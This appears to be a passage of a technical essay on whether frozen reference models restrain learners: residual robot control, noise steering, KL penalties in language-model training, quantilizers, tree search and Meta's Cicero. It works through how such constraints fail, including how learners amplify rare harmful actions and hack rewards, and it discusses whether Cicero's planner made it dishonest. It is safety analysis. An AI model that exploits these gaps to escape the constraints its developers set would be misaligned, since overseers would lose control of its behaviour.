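The quality of the frozen policy matters too. For the lamp task, Gong and colleagues trained one frozen policy for 100 steps and another for 3,000. The correction learned faster and succeeded more often in the end when it was added to the policy trained for longer. In Silver and colleagues' hook task, even a controller that failed 85% of the time was enough to get learning started. A frozen policy helps because it brings the robot near success often enough for the learner to find the reward.

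A capable frozen policy makes useful corrections easier to find, and it may make harmful ones easier to find too. The experiments can't show whether it does, because they all reward the behaviour the designers wanted.

### Corrections only where the frozen policy is unsure

A designer can also limit *when* the learner may act. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, let the correction through only when the frozen policy is uncertain:

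a = a_frozen if uncertainty < τ, and a = a_frozen + c otherwise

They measured uncertainty both by the distance between the robot's current situation and the nearest one in the training data and by the disagreement among several separately trained copies of the policy.

If the threshold τ stayed fixed, this rule would give the frozen policy full control wherever it was confident. A safety designer might want exactly that for a model that confidently refuses harmful requests. But Dodeja and colleagues wanted better performance, so they lowered the threshold as training went on:

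τ = U · exp(−step / d)

Here *U* is the starting threshold and *d* controls how quickly the threshold falls. In one kitchen task *d* was 200,000, so the threshold fell to 37% of its starting value after 200,000 steps and below 1% after a million. By the end, the learner could correct every command.

The researchers also tried keeping the threshold constant, and performance stayed close to the frozen policy's original level. Lowering the threshold to a minimum above zero worked better, but not as well as lowering it to zero. The researchers removed the restriction because it held the learner back.

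The rule also depends on the frozen policy being right when it is confident. In two other kitchen tasks, the training data included undirected play, and the frozen policy could be confident about useless movements. The learner failed to improve on that policy when uncertainty was measured by distance to the data, but disagreement among the copies worked better. A frozen model that is confidently wrong about what is harmful would create the same problem, since the rule would protect its mistakes along with its good judgement.

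*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) instead derives the limits from human operators' corrections of the robot. From these, the method, ARC, learns when to intervene and in which few directions to move the joints. It then fixes both and uses the reward to learn only the correction within those directions, with a penalty on large corrections. The gate that controls when ARC intervenes has to be trained on the moments just before people stepped in. In ten runs of the frozen policy, a gate trained on the moments during human corrections never opened, while one trained on the moments before them opened in all ten.

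ARC's restriction on the direction of corrections could be valuable for safety because it rules out some corrections no matter how much reward they would bring, whereas a smaller λ only weakens every correction.

### Choosing the frozen policy's noise

Instead of adding to the frozen policy's output, a learner can choose one of its inputs. Many robot policies are *diffusion policies*, which start from a list of random numbers, called noise, and refine it in several steps into a motor command. If the refinement itself involves no further chance, the same situation and the same noise always give the same command:

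a = F(s, w)

In this formula, *s* is the situation, *w* is the noise and *F* is the frozen policy. Normally the program draws *w* at random from a bell curve. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to choose *w* instead. The frozen policy still produces every command, and the learner needs no access to the policy's weights.

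The method, called DSRL, raised a robot arm's success at putting a cube in a bowl from 2 of 10 attempts to 9 of 10 after about 40 practice episodes. It also improved π0, a general-purpose robot policy with 3.3 billion weights, which went from switching on a toaster in 5 of 20 attempts to 18 of 20. In a simulated task, steering raised π0's success rate from about 20% to about 100%, while a residual correction brought no significant improvement. *OGPO* (2026) describes a stronger variant that also applies best-of-N sampling to the steering network's proposals.

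Steering keeps the learner within what the frozen policy can output, but it can change how often the policy produces each behaviour. Suppose a robot makes a rough grab whenever a noise value exceeds 2.05, which happens in about 2% of random draws. If rough grabs are quicker and the reward favours speed, the learner can set the value to 2.5 every time, making every grab rough even though the frozen policy has not changed.

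There is a mathematical reason to doubt Wagenmaker and colleagues' argument that a standard diffusion policy turns any noise into a command that resembles its training data. If the demonstrators always steered around an obstacle, half to the left and half to the right, the frozen policy will turn some noise values into "left" and others into "right". Since its output changes continuously with the noise, some values in between must produce "straight ahead". Random draws will rarely produce these values, but a learner that chooses the noise can find them if it is rewarded for hitting the obstacle.

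The two methods therefore have different limits. A small correction can produce commands that the frozen policy never gives, but only if they are close to ones it does give, whereas steering can switch between very different behaviours that the frozen policy already contains. With either method, a sequence of individually ordinary commands can lead the robot into a situation that the demonstrations never covered.

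Steering seems not to depend heavily on the quality of the frozen policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations by experienced, adequate and inexperienced operators. Only the policy from the inexperienced group held the learner back, and the learner soon caught up. They conclude that steering works as long as the frozen policy shows some ability to solve the task.

### From motor skills to conduct

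Nearly all of these experiments measure physical skill, such as whether a peg went into a hole. *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to social conduct, with a robot that crosses a space where people are walking. Its frozen part is a *social force model*, a set of equations in which the goal attracts the robot and people repel it. A learned network adds corrections to the robot's velocity, with no λ to scale them down.

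In simulation, the frozen model alone collided with someone in 19.4% of trials, and the corrected system in 1.2%. The researchers then took a robot trained among simulated people who made way for it and put it among people who ignored it, where it collided in 18 of 30 trials. After 100 more practice episodes with virtual pedestrians, it collided in 12 of 30. It had learned to wait for people to pass instead of cutting in front of them, which made its trips slightly longer.

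Here the learner made the robot more considerate, but it was rewarded for doing so. The reward function gave 1 for reaching the goal and subtracted 0.25 for a collision and smaller amounts for coming uncomfortably close. The frozen model and the reward both favoured avoiding people, so the experiment can't show which would prevail in a conflict. Testing this would require rewarding speed and dropping the collision penalty. With unscaled corrections, I would expect the learner to cancel the frozen model's repulsion, since its network also receives the frozen model's command as input.

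None of these studies tests a moral disposition such as refusing to help with a crime, but the arithmetic of small corrections also applies to language models. A language model gives each possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If a learner can raise or lower every score by at most 0.1, it can multiply the probability of any one word by at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. For a 100-word answer, it can multiply the probability of the whole answer by at most e^20, or about 485 million.

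Tiny changes at every word could therefore make a harmful answer likely, even if the frozen model would almost never give it. A model that went back to refusing after a few words of compliance would resist this, much as the controller with a gain of 0.2 resists drift. We cannot learn from experiments with robot arms whether safety-trained language models go back to refusing in this way.

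## Does a penalty for departing from the frozen model hold the learner?

A robot's learned correction usually has a fixed maximum size. Chat-model training usually sets no limit on how far the learner can depart from the frozen reference, but the objective subtracts β from the reward for every nat of KL divergence. Developers add this penalty partly to prevent *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. How well the penalty works depends on how much reward the unwanted behaviour earns and how often the frozen model already behaves that way.

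### The best policy under the penalty

Let f(a) be the frozen model's probability of action *a*, r(a) the reward and q the learner's policy. The learner maximises:

J(q) = Σ q(a) · r(a) − β · D_KL(q ‖ f)

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. Define a new policy p by multiplying each frozen probability by exp(r/β), then dividing by the total Z so that the results sum to 1:

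p(a) = f(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β · ln[p(a)/f(a)] + β · ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves:

J(q) = β · ln Z − β · D_KL(q ‖ p)

The first term does not depend on the learner. The second is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so p is the only optimum.

For a harmful action h and a safe action s, Z cancels out, as *GARDO* (2025), a method for training diffusion models, also shows:

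p(h)/p(s) = [f(h)/f(s)] · exp([r(h) − r(s)]/β)

Suppose the frozen model takes the harmful action once in 10,000 times, the reward for that action is 1 higher than for the safe one, and β is 0.1. The exponential factor is e^10, or about 22,026. The odds of harm rise from 1 to 9,999 to about 2.2 to 1, so the best policy takes the harmful action about 69% of the time. Its divergence from the frozen model is 5.7 nats, so the penalty is 0.57, which is less than the 0.69 gain in expected reward.

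The next table gives the best policy's rate of harm for other values, with the same reward advantage of 1.

| β | Frozen rate 1 in 100 | Frozen rate 1 in 10,000 | Frozen rate 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

In the middle column, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the rate of harm from 1.5% to 69%. Doubling the reward advantage has the same effect, because only the ratio of reward to β matters. To keep the rate below one in 1,000, a developer would need a β of at least 0.43. Calculating that minimum requires knowing the frozen rate and the reward advantage in advance, and developers rarely know either for a behaviour they have not thought of.

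The formula also gives the best policy for an earlier example, in which a frozen model refused a harmful request 90% of the time and complying earned 0.3 more than refusing. With β at 0.2, always complying was worse than copying the frozen model, but the best policy still complies 33% of the time, more than triple the frozen model's 10%, despite the penalty.

### What the penalty preserves

If the frozen model gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so does the best policy, because zero multiplied by any finite number is still zero. But a small probability can be multiplied into a large one. So even if safety training makes a language model's harmful answers extremely rare, a learner can still come to produce them.

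The penalty preserves the frozen model's preferences among actions that earn the same reward, as policy-gradient training did in the earlier example of a harmful shortcut. This protection weakens when a network can't represent the best policy exactly, which may be the case for real networks. Dymetman illustrates the problem with three answers that pass a test and two that fail. The ideal policy always passes and keeps the frozen model's ratios, giving the passing answers 20%, 44% and 36%. One imperfect policy stays close to those shares but fails 7% of the time. Another fails only 2% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. When β is small enough, the second imperfect policy scores higher, although it has lost most of the frozen model's variety.

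Some training methods also favour certain correct answers over others. In self-distillation, a copy of the model that has seen a correct answer grades the learner's answer word by word. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) shows that the best policy then favours answers that resemble the demonstrations. These tend to be answers the model already gives often, so its existing preferences can become stronger. In a simple simulation, the learner settled on one of two equally rewarded groups of actions, however large the KL penalty was.

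### What a budget of ten nats allows

A designer can also cap the total divergence instead of penalizing each nat. Suppose some event happens in a fraction *f* of the frozen model's episodes, where an episode is one complete conversation or task. Running the frozen model repeatedly and keeping only the episodes in which the event happens gives a policy that always produces the event. Its divergence from the frozen model is ln(1/f).

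With a budget of 10 nats, a learner can therefore always do something that the frozen model does only once in about 22,000 episodes. With 20 nats, it can always do something that the frozen model does only once in about 485 million. Any episode that such a learner produces could also have come from the frozen model.

Developers often track divergence per token (a word or part of a word), but Cohen and colleagues advise them to think about the total instead. A total of 10 nats spread over 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token, which makes the constraint look tight.

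### When the frozen model imitates someone trustworthy

The penalty compares the learner with the frozen model, but the developer may want the learner to stay close to the people whose behaviour the frozen model imitates. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so it can be small between the learner and the frozen model, and small between the frozen model and those people, yet large between the learner and them.

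For example, suppose a trusted person never deletes a customer's records, and an imitator of that person deletes them 0.5% of the time. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.005 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the standard used in training. A learner that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it. But the learner's divergence from the person is infinite, because the learner sometimes deletes records and the person never does.

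Cohen and colleagues prove that a learner penalised for departing from an ideal imitator can still get nearly maximal reward after a new and easily described event. Their proof treats the imitator as a weighted mixture of all computer programs that could predict the person's behaviour. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. Programs that predict well gain weight as data arrives.

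Any program that has predicted the person well so far has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event E happens, and then predicts actions that pursue maximum reward. The variant needs extra code to recognise E, compute the reward and search for good actions. If this code takes Δ bits, the variant starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. Because the two programs make identical predictions until E happens, no amount of data about the person from before E can change the ratio of their weights.

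When E first happens, at least a share 2^−Δ of the mixture therefore predicts reward-seeking behaviour. A learner that switches to that behaviour diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or about 0.69 · Δ nats. If Δ were 20 bits, the total would be at most 13.9 nats, however long the learner went on. Most of the divergence comes at the start, because each reward-seeking action is further evidence for the variants that predicted it, and the imitator then assigns higher probability to more such actions. A learner can also copy the imitator until E happens and leave all the divergence the penalty allows for the switch.

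More data about the person helps only because the remaining new events take longer to describe, which raises Δ. Cohen and colleagues prove that Δ rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. This is because reaching a certain time step is itself a new event, and there is always a later step with a short description, such as "step 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10". They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

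Replacing KL divergence with another measure can make the problem worse. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A 1% limit on this distance would let the learner give a 1% probability to an act that the trusted person never commits, whereas any finite limit on KL divergence from that person's policy would rule the act out. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even if the imitation is perfect.

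### A teacher that stops talking

To test whether a real language model has the same weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines. Another model rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The same Mixtral model was also the agent's frozen reference. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

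The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as is common in industry. When the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty to prevent this, the agent never learned much. The sharp change between neighbouring values of β in the table above may explain why tuning is hard. They then built a network that could not exceed a set divergence over the whole episode and trained agents with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

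The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. These agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into each episode. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several silences, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. With 10 nats, the agents could not produce silence every time, but they used almost all of their allowed divergence moving towards it.

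GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first of each pair.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against frozen model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against frozen model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but the margins are wide and the transcripts plainly show the silence.

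The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind Mixtral's training includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the 10-nat agents stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates human writers but were more than 10 nats from the writers themselves. This step rests on the researchers' judgement because they did not measure the rate in the training data.

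They also retrained the agents on episodes twice as long with the same total budget, which halved the divergence available per token. Silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so the tighter per-token constraint did not improve behaviour.

The experiment had only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others and they considered it insufficiently optimised. That is reasonable for studying successful learners, but it makes the results weak evidence of how often a learner succeeds under a 10-nat budget.

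Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm their theorem directly. The proof depends on reward-maximising behaviour being simple to describe, but silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward. The ideal imitator in the theorem is also impossible to build. They argue that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone building more careful imitators. In the version published in 2025, they still called current systems too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Mixtral dates from around the start of 2024, and today's models are far more capable.

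Mixtral had no safety training in this experiment. A model trained to refuse harmful requests might give harmful responses much lower probabilities than a pure imitator would, so the penalty for producing them would be larger. But a developer who trains against known harms may have no reason to train against a teacher who stays silent.

### The penalty in current training

Newer experiments suggest that a penalty strong enough to stop reward hacking can also stop useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model with a reward it could exploit. When trained without a penalty, the model exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases when its prompt began with the same text as in training. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the exploitation, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's.

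The paper's own method separates the two goals by rewarding the model's answers under a task-specific opening text and penalising departures from the frozen model under a default one. This suppressed reward hacking and kept the gain in accuracy. Where developers apply the penalty can therefore matter as much as its size.

Improving the reward can even make the penalty unnecessary. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared an ordinary learned reward, which can overrate unusual answers, with one designed to underrate them. The learner did much better with a KL penalty when trained on the ordinary reward, but better without one when trained on the pessimistic reward. This suggests that the penalty mainly compensates for errors in the reward and hinders the learner when those errors are small.

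Some developers have dropped the penalty, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo language models as examples. Dymetman reports the argument that the penalty is too conservative for training models to reason at length. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that learners usually stay close to the original model even without a penalty, because training starts from that model and rarely runs to completion.

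### What the learner can find

The formula for the best policy assumes that the learner finds that policy, but a learner with limited attempts may never sample a rare behaviour. A model has good *coverage* of a behaviour if it gives that behaviour enough probability for sampling to find it.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by rewarding models only for producing an exact movie quote. They estimated each probability from 10,000 samples.

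| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The researchers also trained versions of all four models to avoid the quote before rewarding it. The rate was 0.00% in each version, and rewarding the quote did not bring it back. This is encouraging for safety training, because it suggests that a developer can suppress a behaviour so thoroughly that it never occurs in later training and so is never rewarded.

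The protection is weaker when the reward gives partial credit. On a competition mathematics problem, an unmodified model was right 3.9% of the time. Training that rewarded only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%, while training that also rewarded correct intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. A version that had learned to avoid the answer still never reached it, but its average reward for partial steps rose to about 0.6. A harmful strategy that is rewarded in stages, such as skipping one safety check after another to save time, may be easier to find than one rewarded only at the end.

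Testing the original model may not reveal what a learner trained from it can do. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings, such as moving the first digit to the end. Each model could perform either operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. Qu then trained the models with rewards for complete solutions. Two never improved, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached an average success rate of 47.6%.

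According to the training records, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before the training, in 64 attempts at each. That could mean as few as 6 successes in 128,000 attempts. The 9,600 attempts on the test problems had missed this ability because it was so rare. To show with 95% confidence that a model does something less than once in 22,000 episodes, a tester needs about 66,000 episodes in which it never happens, and those episodes must resemble the ones the learner will meet.

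The same experiment suggests that harmless skills can combine into a new ability. After Qu showed the models 100 or 300 examples of combined operations, complete solutions appeared, and reinforcement learning made them much more common. A frozen model that can perform every step of a harmful procedure may not carry out the whole procedure until someone shows it a few examples of the steps combined.

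Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, connect coverage to the penalty mathematically. They define a *coverage coefficient* C as the largest ratio between the best policy's probability of an answer and the frozen model's. They prove that, in a simplified class of models, any algorithm that learns by sampling needs a number of samples of at least the order of:

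min{ C, exp(R_max/β) }

Here R_max is the largest possible reward. In the example with a 69% rate of harm, C is 0.69/0.0001, or about 6,900, and the exponential term is about 22,000. The bound is therefore about 6,900 samples, up to a constant factor. Nicolicioiu and colleagues drew 64,000 answers in one training run on a single graphics processor, so a bound of this size offers little protection.

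The barrier is substantial for much rarer behaviour. Suppose the frozen model takes a harmful action once in a trillion times and β is 0.03. The best policy under the penalty still takes the action 99.7% of the time, but the bound is now about a trillion samples, so the protection comes from the difficulty of finding the action rather than from the penalty.

Foster and colleagues show that deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers that need a reward score, even when coverage is poor, but the learner must still draw many samples from the model. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that best-of-N sampling needs good coverage too, but says that the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning remain unclear.

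### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the frozen model instead of strengthening the penalty. Their *pessimistic imitator* keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

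Suppose there are three plausible models, with these probabilities:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the customer | 70% | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Transfer the call | 30% | 18% | 20% | 18% |
| Delete the records | 0% | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | | 12% |

If one of the models describes the person correctly, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A learner's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person. If the person would never delete the records, a learner under any finite limit cannot delete them either.

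Requests for help become rarer as the imitator learns. The proof shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step add up to a finite total, even over an infinite lifetime. The probability of asking must therefore approach zero on average, but the imitator could still make an unlimited number of requests.

No one yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several separately trained models, but hesitate to rely on this approximation where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far a system surpasses people.

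### Limiting every action

KL divergence is an average, so a learner can use all the divergence it is allowed on one harmful action. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that instead limits how much the probability of *any* action can grow. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a *quantilizer* ranks the frozen model's possible actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities.

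The quantilizer chooses from a fraction q of the frozen model's behaviour, so it can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as the frozen model does. If costs are never negative, its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the frozen model's. Suppose the frozen model causes $1 million of damage once in 10,000 episodes, an expected cost of $100 per episode. The quantilizer's expected cost is then at most $1,000 with q at 0.1, and at most $10,000 with q at 0.01. These limits hold even if the damage earns a high reward. According to MIRI, Taylor also proves that quantilization is the best strategy among those with such a limit on cost.

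A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, from the frozen model. If the frozen model takes an action once in 10,000 times, the quantilizer takes it at most 0.1% of the time. A learner limited only by the same KL divergence could take it about 32% of the time.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the system quantilizes each step separately. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps and the frozen model takes each with probability 1 in 10, so it completes the plan once in 100,000 episodes. If the harmful step always earns the most reward, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 takes it every time and always completes the plan. Quantilizing whole episodes would keep the rate at or below 1 in 10,000, but the system would have to rank complete courses of action in advance. MIRI reports that Taylor found the method weak in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to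 have very good or very bad results.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trustworthy distribution of actions would come from. It also notes that lowering q can seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no special reason to use quantilization in the new agents it builds. MIRI's summary offers the partial answer that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a reward-maximising agent if the frozen model would rarely do so. This is less reassuring when the frozen model is a language model that routinely writes and runs optimisation programs, because building a maximiser could be one of its ordinary actions.

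## Does more planning weaken the frozen model's influence?

A planner uses the frozen model to decide which actions to examine, estimates where each leads, and picks one. In the tree search that many game-playing programs use, the frozen model's influence shrinks as the search runs longer. A designer can instead fix that influence at a set level, as Meta did in Cicero, a program that negotiated with people in the board game Diplomacy. Cicero's language model had learned to write messages that accurately described the program's current plan, but the planner could change the plan after a message was sent. Researchers have disagreed about whether that made Cicero dishonest.

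### How tree search uses a frozen policy

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and similar games, chooses its moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*. It runs many simulations from the current position, each following one line of play until it reaches a position the program has not examined before. A neural network estimates how good that position is, and the program updates the average value of every move along the line.

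At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move *a* with the highest score:

Q(a) + c · f(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the move so far, and f(a) is the probability that the policy network gives it. N counts all earlier simulations through this position, n(a) counts those that tried this move, and c is a constant. After the last simulation, AlphaZero chooses each move with probability proportional to how often it tried that move.

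The policy network affects only the second term, a bonus for exploring. Suppose *c* is 1.25 and the network gives one move a probability of 0.99. The move's bonus is 0.12 if it has received 99 of the first 100 simulations, but only 0.012 if it has received 9,999 of the first 10,000, when a small difference in estimated value can outweigh it.

### How fast the influence shrinks

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what this rule achieves overall. They showed that the share of simulations each action receives approximates the policy *y* that maximises:

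Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ_N · D_KL(f ‖ y), where λ_N = c · √N / (A + N)

Here A is the number of available actions. The objective resembles the KL penalty in chat-model training, but the weight λ_N falls as the search continues, roughly in proportion to 1/√N. The two policies inside the divergence have also changed places. The best policy is:

y(a) = λ_N · f(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1.

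Suppose a frozen policy takes a safe action 99% of the time and a harmful one 1% of the time. Suppose also that the search assigns a value of 0.5 to the safe action and 0.6 to the harmful one. With *c* at 1.25, the formula gives the shares in the third column. The last column repeats the calculation for a frozen policy that takes the harmful action one time in a million.

| Simulations | Weight λ_N | Harmful share, frozen rate 1 in 100 | Harmful share, frozen rate 1 in 1,000,000 |
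|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.329 | 1.4% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 0.123 | 4.5% | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 61% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 88% | 88% |

The change comes after about 150 simulations, when the weight λ_N drops below 0.1, the difference in value between the two actions. From then on, the harmful action's share is close to 1 − λ_N/0.1 and hardly depends on how rare the action was in the frozen policy.

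This happens because the reversed divergence penalises the search for neglecting actions the frozen policy favours, but barely penalises it for taking actions the frozen policy avoids. For a policy that takes the harmful action 88% of the time, the reversed divergence is 2.04 nats if the frozen rate is 1 in 100 and 2.12 nats if it is 1 in a million. In the usual order, the figures are 3.7 and 11.8 nats. A chat-style penalty with the weight in the table's last row would hold the probability of the one-in-a-million action to about 0.3%.

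Simulation counts only approximate the formula. For a fixed target, Grill and colleagues show that the error is at most (A − 1)/(A + N), where A is the number of actions and N the number of simulations. For two actions and 100 simulations, that is about one percentage point. They also built a version of the search that uses the exact solution. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, it did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move and about the same with roughly 24 or more.

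The table assumes a frozen policy, but AlphaZero updates its policy during training. After each search, training moves the policy network towards the search's result, and the updated network guides the next search. If the values in the example stayed the same, five rounds of 100 simulations would raise the harmful share from 1% to 4.5%, 15%, 33%, 53% and then 70%. A single search of 500 simulations from the original policy raises it to only 46%, so freezing the policy slows the loss of its influence but doesn't stop it.

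### Actions the search never tries

The table assumes that the search already has the correct estimate of the harmful action's value, 0.6. The search can get this estimate only by trying the action, and a low prior probability can delay the first attempt for a long time. How long depends on the value the program assigns to untried actions.

If that starting value is 0.5, the search first tries the one-in-100 action after about 100 simulations and the one-in-a-million action after about a million. If the starting value is zero, it takes about 1,800 and 160 billion simulations, respectively. Grill and colleagues list this among AlphaZero's weaknesses, because the search needs many simulations before it tries some useful actions even once. For a safety designer, the delay is useful because an action's rarity can keep a learner from discovering it. As with the KL penalty, rarity gives much less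 protection after the learner has discovered the action.

An action with a prior probability of exactly zero never receives a bonus, so the search will not try it unless its starting value exceeds every other action's score. Many programs exclude actions more firmly by searching only the candidates that a policy network generates.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) did this for Diplomacy in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and give orders to all their units at the same time. A unit has about 26 legal orders on average, so a player with five units has nearly 12 million combinations. The program considered at most 30 of these, which it drew from the most likely choices of a network trained to imitate people, and it could not play any other combination however long it searched.

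How well a list of candidate actions limits the search depends on how the program fills it. If the program draws candidates at random from its frozen policy, as best-of-N sampling does, a rare action will probably appear on the list eventually, and a search that scores it highly can select it after one appearance.

### Fixing the weight on human-like play

Jacob and colleagues also wanted a planner that would keep playing like a person however long it searched. Their method, piKL, uses the same KL penalty as chat-model training, with the human-imitating policy as the reference and a weight λ that stays fixed during the search.

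In the two-action example, a λ of 0.1 holds the harmful action's share at 2.7%, whether the planner runs for a second or a week. With λ at 0.01, the share is 99.6%. A fixed weight therefore keeps the frozen model's influence from fading, but the designer still has to make the weight large enough. In the long run, the divergence from the human policy provably cannot exceed the largest possible reward divided by λ. If scores run from 0 to 1, the limit is 10 nats at a λ of 0.1. At a λ of 0.001, it is 1,000 nats, which is practically no limit.

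In a version of Diplomacy without messages, piKL with λ at 0.1 predicted people's moves about as accurately as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than searches with no human anchor and predicted human moves about 6% better. A weak pull towards human play made the program stronger because success in Diplomacy depends on coordinating with the other players.

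In chess, a little planning made a frozen network play more like the people it imitated. The experiment added an ordinary tree search of 50 simulations to Maia, a network trained on the games of amateur players. Varying the constant *c* changed how closely the search followed the network.

| System | Share of moves by 1900-rated players it predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 53.2% |
| With search, c = 10 | 53.6% |
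| With search, c = 2 | 54.3% |
| With search, c = 0.5 | 52.4% |

People plan when they play chess, and the network had not fully learned to copy the results of their planning. A moderate search made up some of the difference, while a search that followed the network too loosely moved away from human play. The same could happen with conduct if a frozen model imitates a careful person who thinks ahead. But the search and the chess players had the same goal, which was to win. If the planner's reward conflicts with what the person wants, more planning does not tend to bring the system closer to the person.

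Training with search also needs to keep pulling the learner toward the frozen model. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares programs that improved by playing against themselves. One program, DNVI, started from networks that imitated people but moved away from human play as training went on. The paper's own program, Diplodocus, kept a frozen human policy as an anchor throughout training. The more strongly anchored of its two versions improved its score and still predicted human moves well.

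In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, the two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among players who took part in more than two games. The frozen human policy served mainly to forecast what other people would do, and did little to restrain Diplodocus's own moves. To predict the other players, the program assumed values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1. For its own moves after the first turn, it used 0.0001. At that weight, a move that people make a million times less often than the alternative needs only 0.14 percentage points of extra expected score to be worth choosing.

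### How Cicero joined a planner to a language model

Cicero played full Diplomacy, in which players negotiate privately before each turn and their promises aren't binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that it played anonymously in 40 online games against 82 people and averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Language models have advanced enormously since then, but few systems separate a trained dialogue model from a planner so clearly.

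Cicero's dialogue model had 2.7 billion weights. Meta trained it first on text from the internet and then on messages from about 40,000 human games. Each training message came with an *intent*, a list of the moves that the sender and recipient would probably make if the conversation stopped there.

Diplomacy players often lie, so the researchers did not label messages with the moves that players went on to make. If a player promised support and then attacked, that label would have taught the dialogue model to promise support when planning an attack. They instead trained a second model to infer moves from conversations, using only turns in which the players' words seemed to match their actions. Its labels followed what a message said, so the dialogue model learned to associate a promise of support with a plan to give it.

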